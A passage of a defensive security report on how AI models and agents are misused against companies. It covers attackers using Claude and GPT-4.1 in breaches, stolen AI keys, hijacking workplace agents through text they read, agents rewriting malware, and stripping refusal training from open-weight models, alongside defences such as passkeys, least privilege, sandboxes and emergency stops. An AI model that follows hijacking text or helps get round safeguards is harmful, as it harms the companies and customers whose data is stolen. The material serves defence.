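Stolen accounts and keys weaken almost every measure that depends on knowing the user. A ban stops the activity, but it locks out the legitimate owner, and the thief can switch to another key. Identity checks don't help if the attacker uses the account of someone who has already passed them.

Attackers also split their work between providers. In the Mexican case, the attacker used Claude to run commands and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to analyse the data. OpenAI's reviewers might have seen only a request to summarise information about some servers, which is ordinary work for a system administrator. Providers can help each other by sharing findings, but usually only after one of them has noticed something suspicious.

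Providers are most limited in preventing misuse of open-weight models, because people can run them without an account, external classifiers or a reviewer, as in the university phishing study. The models come with refusal training, but users can modify them. Some users will rent computers to run large models, and the hosting company may have its own rules, but the model's developer won't necessarily know what those users are doing.

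Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can't take it back and can only stop offering new copies. Anthropic, by contrast, could withdraw Fable and Mythos from every user in June. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether someone can misuse AI for a cyberattack depends on its developers' safeguards and how they test them. The argument fits models like Claude, which run on servers that Anthropic or its partners control, but it fits much less well once a model is on someone else's computer.

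Restrictions on commercial models therefore delay misuse. The attacker who breached 14 companies used an older Claude model. Once an open-weight model can do the same work, banning such an attacker from Claude will achieve little. Defenders can use the delay to fix flaws, but only if they have access to capable models, which is another reason not to refuse all security work.

### Why the strongest models have no known cyber misuse

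In its September report, which covers December 2025 to August 2026, Anthropic said it found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos. It credits safeguards that greatly reduce the models' ability to do harmful cyber tasks. The only misuse of these models in the report was one case of illicit distillation, which means using a model's answers to train another model without permission.

The models are capable of such work, so something other than a lack of ability must explain the absence of known attacks. With safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 produced working exploits for known flaws in the Firefox browser in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 131 for Opus 5. AISI's July tests, with some filters off, also produced attempts against real targets.

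Restricted access probably explains much of this for Mythos, because few criminals could get an account. For Fable, timing also matters. Goldman (2026) dates its public release to 9 June, so it was available for at most 12 weeks of a nine-month period, and Anthropic suspended it for some of that time. Because investigations take time, an operation that began in August might not have been discovered before the report appeared.

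Limited visibility is harder to assess. Anthropic could only report what it found, and a careful attacker with a stolen key might have escaped notice. But the company keeps more records of Fable's use than it did for many customers of its earlier models, so misuse of Fable should be easier to detect. The switch to Opus 4.8 could also lower the count of Fable cases. If an attacker used Fable but an Opus model answered the harmful requests, investigators might have recorded the case as misuse of Opus.

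Attackers may also have had little reason to switch to newer models. Older Claude models were good enough for the thefts in the report, and a criminal with a working system might not want to rebuild it around a model with stricter filters. That would be a smaller success for the safeguards, since the criminal would carry on with the older model.

The finding is therefore consistent with the safeguards working but doesn't prove that they do. Data from a longer period of public access would be more informative, especially if Anthropic also published how many malicious users tried Fable and gave up.

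### Holding back new models

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Johnson quotes him as writing that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) also reports the pause. Anthropic had separately delayed full internal use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring and controls.

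This is compatible with the September results, in which Fable 5.1's classifiers caught essentially all of the harmful examples in one of Anthropic's tests. A classifier can perform perfectly on a fixed set of examples and still fail against someone trying to get past it. The consequences of a failure also grow with the model's abilities, so a classifier good enough for one model may not be good enough for a more capable one.

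OpenAI, by contrast, released GPT-6 Astra broadly on 3 September, although, according to its *Safety overview* (2026), Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. At that level, a model with the right tools can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its protections for the release. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the company limited Astra's security work to defensive tasks such as code review, and plans to allow trusted users more kinds of security work later.

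Restricted release gives defenders the benefits sooner but relies on the filters from the first day. A pause avoids that risk while it lasts, but it does nothing about the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models that attackers were already using. It also applies only to Anthropic. Amodei hopes other companies will follow its example, but until they do, an attacker who wants a newer model can try another provider.

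## Which misuse cases are most plausible in a company?

The most plausible case is personalised phishing of a company's staff, followed by an outsider using stolen credentials and an agent to take data. Theft of AI keys is third. Next come an employee using the company's agent to collect data and an outsider hijacking that agent, but there is too little evidence to say confidently which of these two is more likely. Deliberately weakened code is the least likely of the six cases, although it could do more damage than most of the others.

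### Five criteria for plausibility

Documented occurrence means published cases against real organisations, which count for more than experiments. Access needed is what the misuser must have before starting, such as an email address or a job at the company. Skill and cost cover the misuser's expertise, time and money. Payoff is what the misuser gains. The chance of early detection matters because a company can stop an attempt it notices quickly, and an employee who expects to get caught may not try.

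None of these criteria measures the damage to the company, which can be far greater than the misuser's payoff. Verizon describes the 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, which disrupted its business for five weeks and cost an estimated £1.9 billion across about 5,000 organisations. By comparison, the median ransom in Verizon's data was under $140,000. Verizon doesn't connect the Jaguar Land Rover attack with AI, but damage can also exceed the payoff when an attacker uses agents.

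The ranking only compares the misuse cases with each other. Verizon counts breaches but not the companies that had none, so its data can't show how likely a particular company is to have a breach in a given year.

### How breaches begin

Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) covers more than 22,000 breaches between November 2024 and October 2025. The table shows how they began, leaving out those that employees caused by mistake or by misusing their access. It also shows how many breaches involved a third party, such as a supplier.

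| | All organisations | Fewer than 1,000 employees | Retailers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began with a software vulnerability | 31% | 26% | 42% |
| Began with phishing | 16% | 9% | 9% |
| Began with stolen credentials | 13% | 13% | 14% |
| Involved a third party | 48% | 55% | 68% |

Stolen credentials matter more than you would expect from the 13% figure for the first step, because attackers used them at some stage in 39% of breaches. Google Cloud's 83% figure, mentioned earlier, is higher still, but it is for cloud compromises and isn't limited to the first step.

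Insiders played a part in 12% of breaches, down from 18% a year earlier. Many had made a mistake, such as sending a file to the wrong person. Insiders deliberately misused their access in 766 breaches, or 3.4% of the total. Where the motive was known, 60% of these insiders acted for convenience. Verizon gives the example of an employee who emails company data to a personal account to work from home. About a third wanted money, 4% had a grudge and 4% were spying. If the known motives are typical, about 300 breaches, or 1.4% of the total, involved an insider with a motive other than convenience.

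These figures are a baseline for ordinary breaches and don't show how many involved agents. They are also more than a year old. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that they predate the surge in attackers' use of AI to find vulnerabilities, so the share of breaches that begin with a vulnerability may have grown since.

### The six cases compared

| Case | Documented occurrence | Access needed | Skill and cost | Payoff | Chance of early detection |
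|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised phishing of staff | Strong | Email addresses | Low | A way in | Fair, if staff report emails |
| Outsider takes data using stolen credentials and an agent | Strong | A working credential | Low to moderate, and falling | High | Poor, if the theft takes only hours |
| Theft of AI keys | Strong, but mostly from one provider | An exposed key | Low | Moderate | Poor |
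| Employee collects data with the company's agent | None with an agent, strong without one | A job at the company | Very low | Moderate | Poor |
| Hijacking of a workplace agent | Moderate | A way to get text to the agent | Moderate | Depends on the agent's permissions | Uncertain |
| Deliberate weakening of code | Weak | A developer's job or an accepted contribution | Moderate | Delayed and uncertain | Poor |

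The next table ranks the cases from most to least likely and lists damage separately.

| Case | Likelihood | Confidence | Possible damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised phishing of staff | Highest | High | Small by itself, severe if it leads to a break-in |
| Outsider takes data using stolen credentials and an agent | High | High | Severe |
| Theft of AI keys | Fairly high for companies that have keys | Moderate | Usually a large bill and some awkward questions |
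| Employee collects data with the company's agent | Moderate | Low | Moderate to severe |
| Hijacking of a workplace agent | Moderate | Low | Anything from trivial to severe |
| Deliberate weakening of code | Low | Low | Severe if many customers use the software |

### Phishing and stolen credentials

Phishing is the most plausible misuse case. The attacker needs only email addresses, a personalised email written by AI costs about three cents, and about one in ten university employees clicked. Phishing was also the most common technique when attackers sought help from Anthropic's service with getting into organisations, making up 44% of the techniques, compared with 32% for exploiting vulnerabilities.

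Verizon notes that phishing's share of breaches has barely changed in several years, and suggests that AI may not be making phishing more successful against organisations. A company can therefore be confident that it will receive phishing emails written with AI, but much less confident that they will do more harm than earlier phishing emails.

An outsider needs a working credential to steal data. Credentials are harder to get than email addresses, but they are often for sale. Help Net Security reports that among ransomware victims with an earlier credential leak, half had suffered the leak within 95 days of the attack. Leaked credentials can therefore contribute to an attack within months.

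Agents have also reduced the work that follows. *AI is Handling Cyber Attacks for Criminals* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a campaign, investigated by the security company Check Point, in which agents produced over 400,000 messages across 292 targets, about 1,370 per target. The attacker gave no instructions after the initial set-up. The message count measures how much the agents did, not how many targets they broke into, and agents in such attacks still make mistakes.

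An intruder can use a single stolen account to reach much more important systems. In 16% of the organisations in one Verizon dataset, an intruder with an ordinary account had at least an 80% chance of taking over a key administrator account or system.

The two cases overlap because phishing is one way to steal credentials. Several of the thefts described earlier began with a software vulnerability rather than a credential. Data theft by outsiders might rank first if the case included every such theft carried out with an agent.

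### Stolen AI keys

People who steal keys often don't choose their victims. Anthropic reports that one suspected ShinyHunters affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for credentials that developers had left inside. Even a small, little-known company could become a victim this way if it left a key in its app.

The risk depends on how a company buys AI. If it only pays for a ready-made assistant, it may have no API keys to steal, although a thief could still take over an employee's logged-in session. A company that has built a model into its own products probably has several keys, perhaps including forgotten ones that a former developer created.

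Confidence is only moderate because most of the known cases come from Anthropic.

### Employees and hijackers

An employee already has the access and the agent needed to collect data. There is no published case of an employee using an agent to steal data, so this case's ranking is based on how insiders took data before they had agents. Verizon finds that financially motivated insiders take data to a new employer or use it to start a competing business. An employee who would once have spent a weekend copying files would probably now ask an agent to find the useful ones. Many employees are used to asking AI for help, since 45% now regularly use it on company devices, up from 15% a year earlier.

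Hijackers need an agent that follows their instructions and has permission to do something useful to them. As described earlier, the real cases have mostly affected AI vendors and the systems behind AI products, not workplace assistants.

Companies may also have more agents to hijack than they realise. At the average company in Verizon's data, more than 15% of users had installed unauthorised AI browser extensions. These extensions often collect information about the pages users visit, which can include internal company pages.

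Employee misuse ranks slightly above hijacking because every company has employees with access, while many agents still can't do much without approval. This order could easily be wrong. Hijacking would rank first at a company whose assistant reads outside email and sends messages without approval.

### Weakened code

Weakened code is the least plausible of these cases because there is no clear published example of an employee using an agent to produce it, and because an employee can often copy customer data directly instead.

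People can clearly get developer jobs under false names. Verizon estimates that North Korean IT workers have used about 15,000 stolen identities, with each worker typically using three to five at a time. That would mean roughly 3,000 to 5,000 workers. Some employers were surprised that these workers were among their best new recruits.

Quite a few companies have probably given a developer's access to an impostor, but there is little evidence that these impostors sabotage the software. Most of their known activity was aimed at earning salaries. Some in the industry suspect that they also help state-sponsored hackers get into company systems, but Verizon couldn't find enough data to support this.

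### India's warning about payments

The six cases mostly concern stealing information, but an intruder who can change a company's records may be able to steal money too. CERT-In, the Indian government's Computer Emergency Response Team, warned of this on 20 November 2026 and rated the warning Critical.

CERT-In's *Advisories* describes attackers who altered business records or approval arrangements, then relied on the normal payment process to send the money. Some incidents affected service providers that support government-linked payments, and others affected platforms that pay vendors or partners. If someone changes the bank account in a supplier's record, for example, a manager can correctly approve a genuine invoice and still pay a thief. IANS's *CERT-In warns of AI-driven cyberattacks targeting payment systems across sectors* (2026) explains that such payments are hard to spot immediately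 because they go through trusted systems and established procedures.

AI's role in the payment fraud is less clear than the headlines suggest. IANS writes that criminals are using AI-powered tools to manipulate payment workflows. CERT-In warns of both payment fraud and attacks by AI agents, but it says it identified the agents in "separate threat-hunting activities" and doesn't say that they altered payment records.

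Earlier Indian warnings connect AI with financial theft more directly. Deccan Chronicle's *Cert-In* (2026) reports on an early-November advisory, an update to a 9 October warning, about a campaign against lenders, payment companies and cryptocurrency exchanges. The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) quotes CERT-In as saying agents had cut the time between first access and final impact "from days to a few hours" in a financially motivated campaign. India's cybercrime centre reported unauthorised transactions worth several crore (tens of millions of) rupees. For the November incidents outside the financial sector, CERT-In did not name an attacker or say how much was lost.

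The warning is good evidence that payment records are a target, but weaker evidence that agents are the ones changing them. It doesn't change the order of the six cases, but it raises the possible damage from any case where the misuser can edit records as well as read them.

### One company with three agents

Suppose the online shop has grown to 400 employees and 200,000 customers. It now has a mail assistant for staff, a coding agent for its developers and a customer service agent connected to the order database. All the numbers in this example are invented.

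The mail assistant can read whatever the employee using it can read. An outsider would need that employee's session or a way to hijack the assistant by email, but the employee could misuse it with the access they already have. The possible loss depends on what the employee can read. A warehouse worker's assistant might expose shift plans, while the finance director's might expose supplier contracts and planned redundancies. Removing access that employees don't need would limit the loss in every case. Requiring the employee to approve every outgoing message would help against a hijacker, but not against a dishonest employee, who would approve their own request.

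The coding agent can read the shop's source code and propose changes. To misuse it, someone would need a developer's account or a way to place instructions in something the agent reads. The shop could lose its source code, any credentials the agent can see and the use of its AI key. A planted weakness could also expose customers later.

The loss would be smaller if the agent had credentials only for a test system with made-up customers and couldn't release its own changes. A spending limit would also help. If a thief used $1,500 worth of AI a day for three weeks, the shop would owe $31,500. A monthly limit of $3,000 would stop the thief after two days at most, but it would stop the shop's own agent too, so the developers would need a second key.

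The customer service agent could cause the greatest loss. Anthropic observes that attackers who get into a company typically go straight to its databases to look for customer data. A misuser would need a customer service employee's sign-in or the agent's own credential, but a hijacker might need neither, because the agent's job is to read messages from strangers.

If the agent can search the whole database, someone misusing it could copy all 200,000 of the shop's records in one night. If the database lets the agent open a customer's record only while that customer has an open enquiry, and the shop has 300 open enquiries at a time, that person could copy about 300 records that night, or 0.15% of the total. This would still be a breach, but the shop could telephone everyone affected.

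The agent can also issue refunds. If automatic refunds are limited to $100 each and $5,000 a day, a misuser who went unnoticed for a weekend could take at most $10,000. India's warning suggests also restricting changes to payment details. The agent may need to read these details to answer a customer's question, but it rarely needs to change them, and it should not be able both to change a record and to approve a payment based on it.

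The most plausible serious incident at this shop therefore begins with a phishing attack on a customer service employee. Its severity depends mainly on what the agent is allowed to do.

### Attackers nobody caught

Published cases overrepresent attackers who got caught, so the ranking could reflect what investigators are good at finding. Extortionists are especially visible because they have to contact their victims, while someone who quietly copies a customer list may not appear in any statistics. Verizon now collects data in bulk from public extortion and espionage campaigns and from the activity of ransomware groups, which makes visible attackers even more prominent.

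Counting attackers who weren't caught would probably move data theft by outsiders up the ranking. They would include careful criminals, spies and people who run open-weight models on their own computers. Phishing would remain near the top because the evidence for it includes experiments and a company can count the suspicious emails in its own filter.

Key theft and hijacking are harder to judge. Many more key thieves may have gone unnoticed, but key theft could also seem too prominent because Anthropic can see activity on its own service. A company whose agent leaked data might blame a bug and never discover the hijacker. Attackers who avoid detection may also be more skilled than those in the published cases. If so, those cases would understate the damage as well as the number of attacks.

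### Insiders nobody noticed

Companies can easily miss insider misuse. Verizon reports that a simple review of employees' activity when they resign has caught numerous breaches, which suggests that companies without one miss some.

The share of breaches involving insiders also varies too much to reflect only how honest and careful employees are. Insiders, including those who made mistakes, were involved in 20% of breaches in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, 12% in North America and 1% in Asia and the Pacific. Verizon warns that its view of each region depends on disclosure laws and on which organisations supply the data. Among companies known to have fewer than 1,000 employees, outsiders were responsible for practically all of the 7,152 breaches, probably because so many involved ransomware.

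About 300 breaches in Verizon's data involved insiders with motives beyond convenience, and about 3,200 began with phishing. By a rough calculation, if companies noticed every phishing breach, they would have to miss about nine in ten cases of insider misuse for the two to be equally common. That is a lot, but it is possible because insider misuse is so hard to detect. Employee misuse could therefore plausibly rank above key theft, and its fourth place is one of the least certain in the ranking.

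No such calculation is possible for planted weaknesses, because there is no count of known cases. But a weakness does harm only when someone exploits it, and companies notice some of those break-ins. Verizon indicates that most of the vulnerabilities attackers exploited were in products from outside vendors. A company's own developers could have planted only some of the others, most of which were probably ordinary mistakes. These figures leave out planted weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet.

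## Which defences address these cases?

The most dependable defences limit what a stolen password or a misdirected agent can do, so they help even when nobody recognises the attack. Mail filters, malware signatures and trained employees all miss well-made attacks. Most advice on defences relies on case studies and expert judgement, though, because researchers have measured few of these defences against attackers who use agents.

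### Sign-ins that a fake page can't capture

When an employee types a password into a fake page, the attacker gets it. A one-time code adds limited protection, because the fake page can pass the code on to the real site within seconds.

A passkey avoids this problem. The employee's phone, computer or security key holds a secret and uses it only for the web address where the employee registered it. An imitation site has a different address, so the device doesn't use the secret there, however convincing the page is or however personalised the email that led to it.

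Czybik and colleagues think the most reliable protection against phishing is technical controls, including a second proof of identity for every critical service. Their experiment counted only clicks, so it didn't measure how much these controls help.

To introduce passkeys, a company has to register everyone's devices, replace software that accepts only passwords and help people who lose their phones. That help can become a weak point, because an attacker who persuades the help desk to reset an employee's sign-in doesn't need the passkey.

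Some companies instead ask employees to approve each sign-in by tapping a prompt on their phone. NIST's *Back to the Future* describes how attackers send one prompt after another until the victim approves a malicious sign-in.

A passkey also doesn't protect session tokens. NIST recommends tying them to a key on one device, so that a copied token won't work elsewhere. This would stop many token thefts, but it wouldn't stop an attacker who controls the employee's own computer, as in the Binance case.

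### Sign-in processes worth switching off

Passkeys would not reliably have stopped the main phishing technique of the Russian espionage group GTG-20006. The group abused device code sign-in, which exists for equipment such as televisions, where typing a password is awkward. The user approves the sign-in on the genuine website from another device. In this case, the victim approved the attacker's access.

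A company can switch this process off for everyone who doesn't need it. Most office workers wouldn't notice, though meeting-room screens and some developers' tools may need an exception.

Anthropic found that the group also had AI register the attackers' devices with victims' organisations, which helped them keep their access. Companies should require approval for new devices and, after a break-in, check which devices are registered, because resetting the victim's password may not remove the intruder.

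### Filters and public information

The university's mail filter missed almost every phishing email, so a company can't count on software to recognise a well-written message. Filters become more useful once someone reports an email, because the company can then search for others from the same sender and delete them.

Even a few reports can be enough. If 2% of recipients report a phishing email, a campaign that reaches 1,000 employees will produce about 20 reports. But if it reaches only ten, the chance that anyone will report it is less than one in five. Attackers can also change senders and web addresses between emails.

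Reducing public information about employees is harder to justify as a defence. Czybik and colleagues recommend removing unnecessary personal details, but acknowledge that universities and public bodies often have to publish names, roles and email addresses. Shortening a long staff page may achieve little, since the AI used only a few facts in its most effective emails. Removing everything would help more, but customers and colleagues need to be able to find staff.

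### What the university's training results show

The university had run two phishing exercises in 2024, before the AI experiment. The table compares them with the experiment's handwritten generic email, which followed the same pattern as the earlier messages.

| Message | Recipients | Delivered | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlook password, 2024 | Academic staff | 3,652 | 192 | 5.3% |
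| Webex password, 2024 | Non-academic staff | 2,607 | 182 | 7.0% |
| Nextcloud password, later experiment | Both | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

The combined rate for 2024 was 6.0%, so clicks on this kind of message fell by about a third. Czybik and colleagues suggest that employees may have become more aware, but they also mention other possible reasons, such as more people being on holiday or more inactive accounts.

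The mix of recipients also affects the click rate. In the later experiment, 86% of the people who were sent the password message had no public information online, compared with 48% of the whole workforce, and these people clicked less on generic emails. Adjusting for this raises the combined click rate for the experiment's two generic emails from 3.9% to about 4.8%, so roughly two-fifths of the gap with 2024 can be explained without any change in employees' skill.

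The university also had no untrained group for comparison. Employees may have learned from the training to recognise password notices, or they may have found a message about Nextcloud less interesting than one about Outlook.

The results are even less informative about personalised phishing. The same workforce clicked on 10.4% of the AI's personal emails, so training didn't make people immune. But without training, the rate might have been 10% or 20%. To measure the effect of training, the university would have to train a random half of its staff and send personalised emails to everyone.

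Some other studies of training found a benefit, while others found little. Training still needs to cover more than urgent requests and threats, because the few recipients of the AI's personal emails who answered a survey reported little pressure to click. This evidence is weak, since only 19 people completed the survey across all types of email.

*Cyber roundup new AI agent risks and how to address them*, from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, recommends training people for the situations they face in their own jobs. Finance staff could practise phoning a supplier to check new bank details. An hour of training a year for each of the online shop's 400 employees would take about ten working weeks in total. That may be worthwhile if it makes people report suspicious emails sooner, even if they click on links in them almost as often.

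### Limiting what an intruder can take

Least privilege limits what an attacker can do with one stolen credential. At a North African government technology authority, GTG-20006 stole credentials for a remote-access device and used them to take over the central account server. It then copied more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on more than half a million companies. Separating the two systems more strictly could have limited the theft to the data the remote-access device needed.

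Least privilege takes constant maintenance because employees change jobs and projects end. If permissions are too narrow, people have to wait for access and may share accounts to avoid the delay.

Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use them. One ShinyHunters affiliate used a victim's AI key for about three weeks. If the key had expired after an hour, the affiliate could have used it for an hour at most.

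An agent can still do damage in an hour, and a thief who controls the system that issues credentials can request new ones. The company's software also has to renew its credentials automatically, and if the issuing service fails, everything that depends on it may stop.

Limits on bulk export address the theft itself. GTG-20006 exported entire mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components. Few employees need to export a whole mailbox, so a company can reserve that function for administrators.

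Restrictions on outbound traffic work in a similar way. A customer database may need to communicate with only a few other systems, so the company can block every other destination. This will sometimes break a legitimate new service until someone adds it to the list of permitted destinations. It also won't stop a thief who sends data through a permitted service, such as the company's own cloud storage.

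### Alerts on unusual volume

An alert on unusual volume forces a thief to copy data slowly or risk detection. Suppose the online shop's customer service agent normally opens 300 customer records a day, and the shop sets an alert at 450. A thief who stays below that threshold can take almost 150 extra records a day, so copying all 200,000 would take more than three and a half years. With no alert to avoid, the thief could use the agent to copy them all overnight.

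The response also has to be fast. One ShinyHunters affiliate copied over 2,100 sets of sign-in tokens in 34 hours. Assuming a steady pace, the affiliate would already have had about 740 sets if someone had read an alert and stopped the theft after 12 hours. An automatic pause after 20 minutes would have limited the loss to about 20 sets.

Automatic pauses also interrupt legitimate work, such as a large sale or a planned move to a new database. The company can schedule exceptions, but an intruder who learns the schedule could wait for one.

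### Signatures and behaviour

A malware signature is a recognisable feature of a known malicious program, such as a piece of its code. Evading signatures used to take attackers a lot of work, because they had to rewrite a program each time security products learned to detect it.

Agents make rewriting malware much faster. Suppose security companies need one day to detect a new version and distribute its signature, and the attacker starts on the next version only once the current one is blocked. The malware is then blocked 93% of the time if rewriting takes two weeks, but only 4% of the time if agents can do it in an hour.

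GTG-20006 automated this cycle, and other attackers use AI to disguise malware in different ways. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes HONESTCUE, a program that prompts Gemini for new ways to disguise its code. Another program, LONGSTREAM, resembles an administrator's tool because it contains harmless filler, including 32 checks of whether daylight saving time is in effect.

Signatures are still useful against the many attackers who reuse old malware. But an attacker can rewrite a password stealer repeatedly, and every version still has to get the passwords. A company therefore also needs to watch what programs do, such as reading the browser's saved passwords or sending a large file to an unfamiliar address.

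Some attempts to avoid detection create clues. GTG-20006's malware stopped victims' computers from receiving security updates, so a company could investigate any computer whose updates suddenly stop.

Behavioural detection works less well when the intruder has valid credentials and uses the company's ordinary tools. It also raises false alarms that someone has to investigate. Anthropic's discovery of the suspected Chinese espionage campaign shows that sustained activity can expose agents, but it doesn't show how often ordinary companies would detect them.

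### How settled the advice on agents is

Official advice on using agents safely is recent and partly provisional. The most detailed is the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other agencies, including the US National Security Agency and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The online shop's customer service agent exceeds this limit because it can read customer records and issue refunds.

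The NCSC also published its own advice in May, telling organisations to start small and plan for failure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. In August, after several incidents in which AI models took unsanctioned or unintended actions, it added interim advice, which formal guidance will eventually replace.

NIST is still planning security controls for agents through its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* project, and the only outline it has released so far covers predictive AI. NIST renamed the project in October because a US executive order required agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". NIST is also still collecting comments for a separate project on agent identity, according to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

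One of that project's open questions is how to apply least privilege to agents. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, ask how a company can set minimum permissions when it can't fully predict what an agent will need to do. They also ask how to decide whether a user may see an answer that combines data from several sources, which limiting access to individual files doesn't settle.

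TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes a related principle called least agency, which means giving an agent only as much autonomy as it needs for safe, limited tasks. For example, a company can restrict an agent's privileges by limiting its permission to issue refunds, or restrict its agency by requiring it to ask someone before deciding on a refund.

### A separate identity for each agent

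Agents often use an employee's account. If a shop's records show that the finance director opened 300 contracts, nobody can tell whether the director, the shop's AI assistant or a thief did it. If the assistant had its own identity, the records would list its actions separately, along with the name of the person who asked for them.

A separate identity also lets the shop give the assistant fewer permissions than the director has, and cut it off without locking the director out. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends keeping a register of approved agents and denying access to any others. This helps because companies often don't realise agents are running on their systems, according to Keren Katz, who helped lead OWASP (2025)'s work on agent risks.

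Checking identity alone doesn't stop a dishonest employee. In one invented scenario from the Australian guidance, an employee outside the privileged IT group asks a software update agent to install a patch and delete the firewall's logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. The company could have prevented this by checking the employee's permissions as well as the agent's, and by not letting agents change logs. The agencies also recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it.

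Logs that connect each action to a person make misuse easier to investigate and may deter employees who know about them. But agents produce long, repetitive logs in which important actions can be hard to find. The logs may also contain confidential requests and data, so the company has to protect them from theft too.

### Human approval and emergency stops

Human approval can stop a hijacked agent before it sends a file or changes a bank account. It works best for actions that are rare and hard to undo. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises people to decide in advance which actions need approval, rather than leave that decision to the agent.

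Asking users for approval too often makes it less effective. NIST warns of consent fatigue, in which users who receive constant requests click "allow" without thinking. If the shop's mail assistant asked an employee for permission 60 times a day, the employee would probably approve a malicious request as quickly as the others. If it asked only before sending attachments outside the company, the employee might see two requests a day and read both.

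Payments and large exports need approval from a second person, in case the user is dishonest. That slows work down, and two busy managers can still approve something that neither has checked.

The NCSC also advises companies not to rely only on the safeguards built into a model. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC recommends running higher-risk agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment with access only to what the task requires. A sandbox limits the damage whether the user, an outsider or the agent causes the problem, though an agent may find a weakness in it.

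Companies should also be able to stop an agent immediately, which CIR Magazine's *NCSC* describes as the ability to "pull the plug". The shop would need to cut off the agent's network access, revoke its credentials, and have employees ready to answer customers in the meantime.

### Add-ons and AI keys

An approved list of add-ons reduces the chance that an employee will install one that steals data. The company also has to approve specific versions, because an update can make a safe add-on dangerous. The Australian guidance warns of malicious tools with names similar to legitimate ones, and of agents that choose a tool because its description sounds persuasive. A person who checks a tool's publisher and the permissions it requests can catch some of these problems.

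Vetting takes time, and employees may install add-ons without approval if they have to wait weeks for an answer. It also can't guarantee safety, since some of the scanners Hu and colleagues tested missed most malicious tools, so even an approved add-on should have as little access as possible.

Companies should protect AI keys as carefully as the passwords to their live systems. NIST says that people often leave keys in configuration files, notes and logs, where many others can read them.

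The easiest precaution is for the online shop to search its own apps and code for exposed keys before every release. If a key is already public, the shop has to replace it, because deleting it from the app won't remove it from the copies people have downloaded. Using a separate key for each product also makes unusual spending easier to trace and lets the shop disable one key without stopping its other products.

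### Reviewing code that agents write

The best protection against a planted weakness is a reviewer who didn't write or request the change. That person can ask what the software should refuse to do, such as show one customer another's invoice. Review is slow, so reviewers should concentrate on the riskiest changes, such as those to sign-in, payments and permissions. In the DryRun experiment that Help Net Security describes, the change that added player accounts and saved games to a racing game produced the most problems for all three agents. DryRun recommends reviewing the design before any code exists, because many of the flaws came from early decisions that the agents then carried out.

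Automated scanning can cover every change, but simple scanners look for known dangerous patterns and often miss a security check that is absent or disconnected. Every codebase in the experiment contained a component to limit repeated requests, but no agent had connected it to the application. A scanner that only confirmed the component was present would have missed this.

The vendor DryRun reports that its own tool, which analyses how the parts of a program work together, found 88% of the flaws planted in four types of application. At that rate, if a program had ten independent flaws, the tool would have only about a 28% chance of finding them all. Deliberately disguised flaws could be harder to find. The 88% figure also doesn't account for false alarms, which were a serious problem with the combined scanners in Hu and colleagues' study.

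Records of who requested a change and which agent wrote it help the shop investigate a flaw and find other changes from the same source, but they don't prevent flaws. A dishonest developer could generate code with an agent elsewhere and paste it in, so a missing agent record doesn't prove that a person wrote the code.

Companies also need to check dependencies, the outside components that their software uses. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that the criminal group TeamPCP compromised AI-related software components and tried to use them to reach companies' wider networks. A company that keeps a list of its components and their versions can quickly find out whether it uses a compromised one. Waiting a few days before installing a new version gives others time to notice malicious code, but also delays security fixes.

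### Defenders' own use of AI

Defenders can use the same abilities as attackers, with the advantage that they can examine their software before releasing it. Google uses an agent called Big Sleep to find vulnerabilities and a tool called CodeMender to fix them. Google presents these as proof that AI can be a powerful tool for defenders, but gives no success rate for either in its May 2026 report.

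AI could help defenders find flaws in code. Criminals probably used it to find one in a widely used administration tool, which let someone with a valid password skip the second proof of identity. The developer had written an exception that contradicted the rule the code was supposed to enforce. Google explains that traditional scanners tend to miss such contradictions because the code appears to work, while advanced models can compare the rule with the exception. Google worked with the developer to address the flaw and may have prevented a mass attack.

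Google adds that models still struggle with complicated rules about who may access what in a large company. An AI reviewer may therefore detect a contradiction in a sign-in check but miss that warehouse staff shouldn't see supplier contracts, unless someone has written that rule down.

Companies can also have a second agent check tasks before the first agent carries them out, as the Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends. This costs less than having a person check every time, but the same misleading email might fool both agents. The second agent would be more useful if it checked the proposed action against fixed rules and never read the email.

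Finding flaws faster helps only if companies also fix them faster. If an AI tool reports 500 possible flaws and the security team can investigate 20 a week, the team will need almost six months to get through them, and attackers may find some of the same flaws first.
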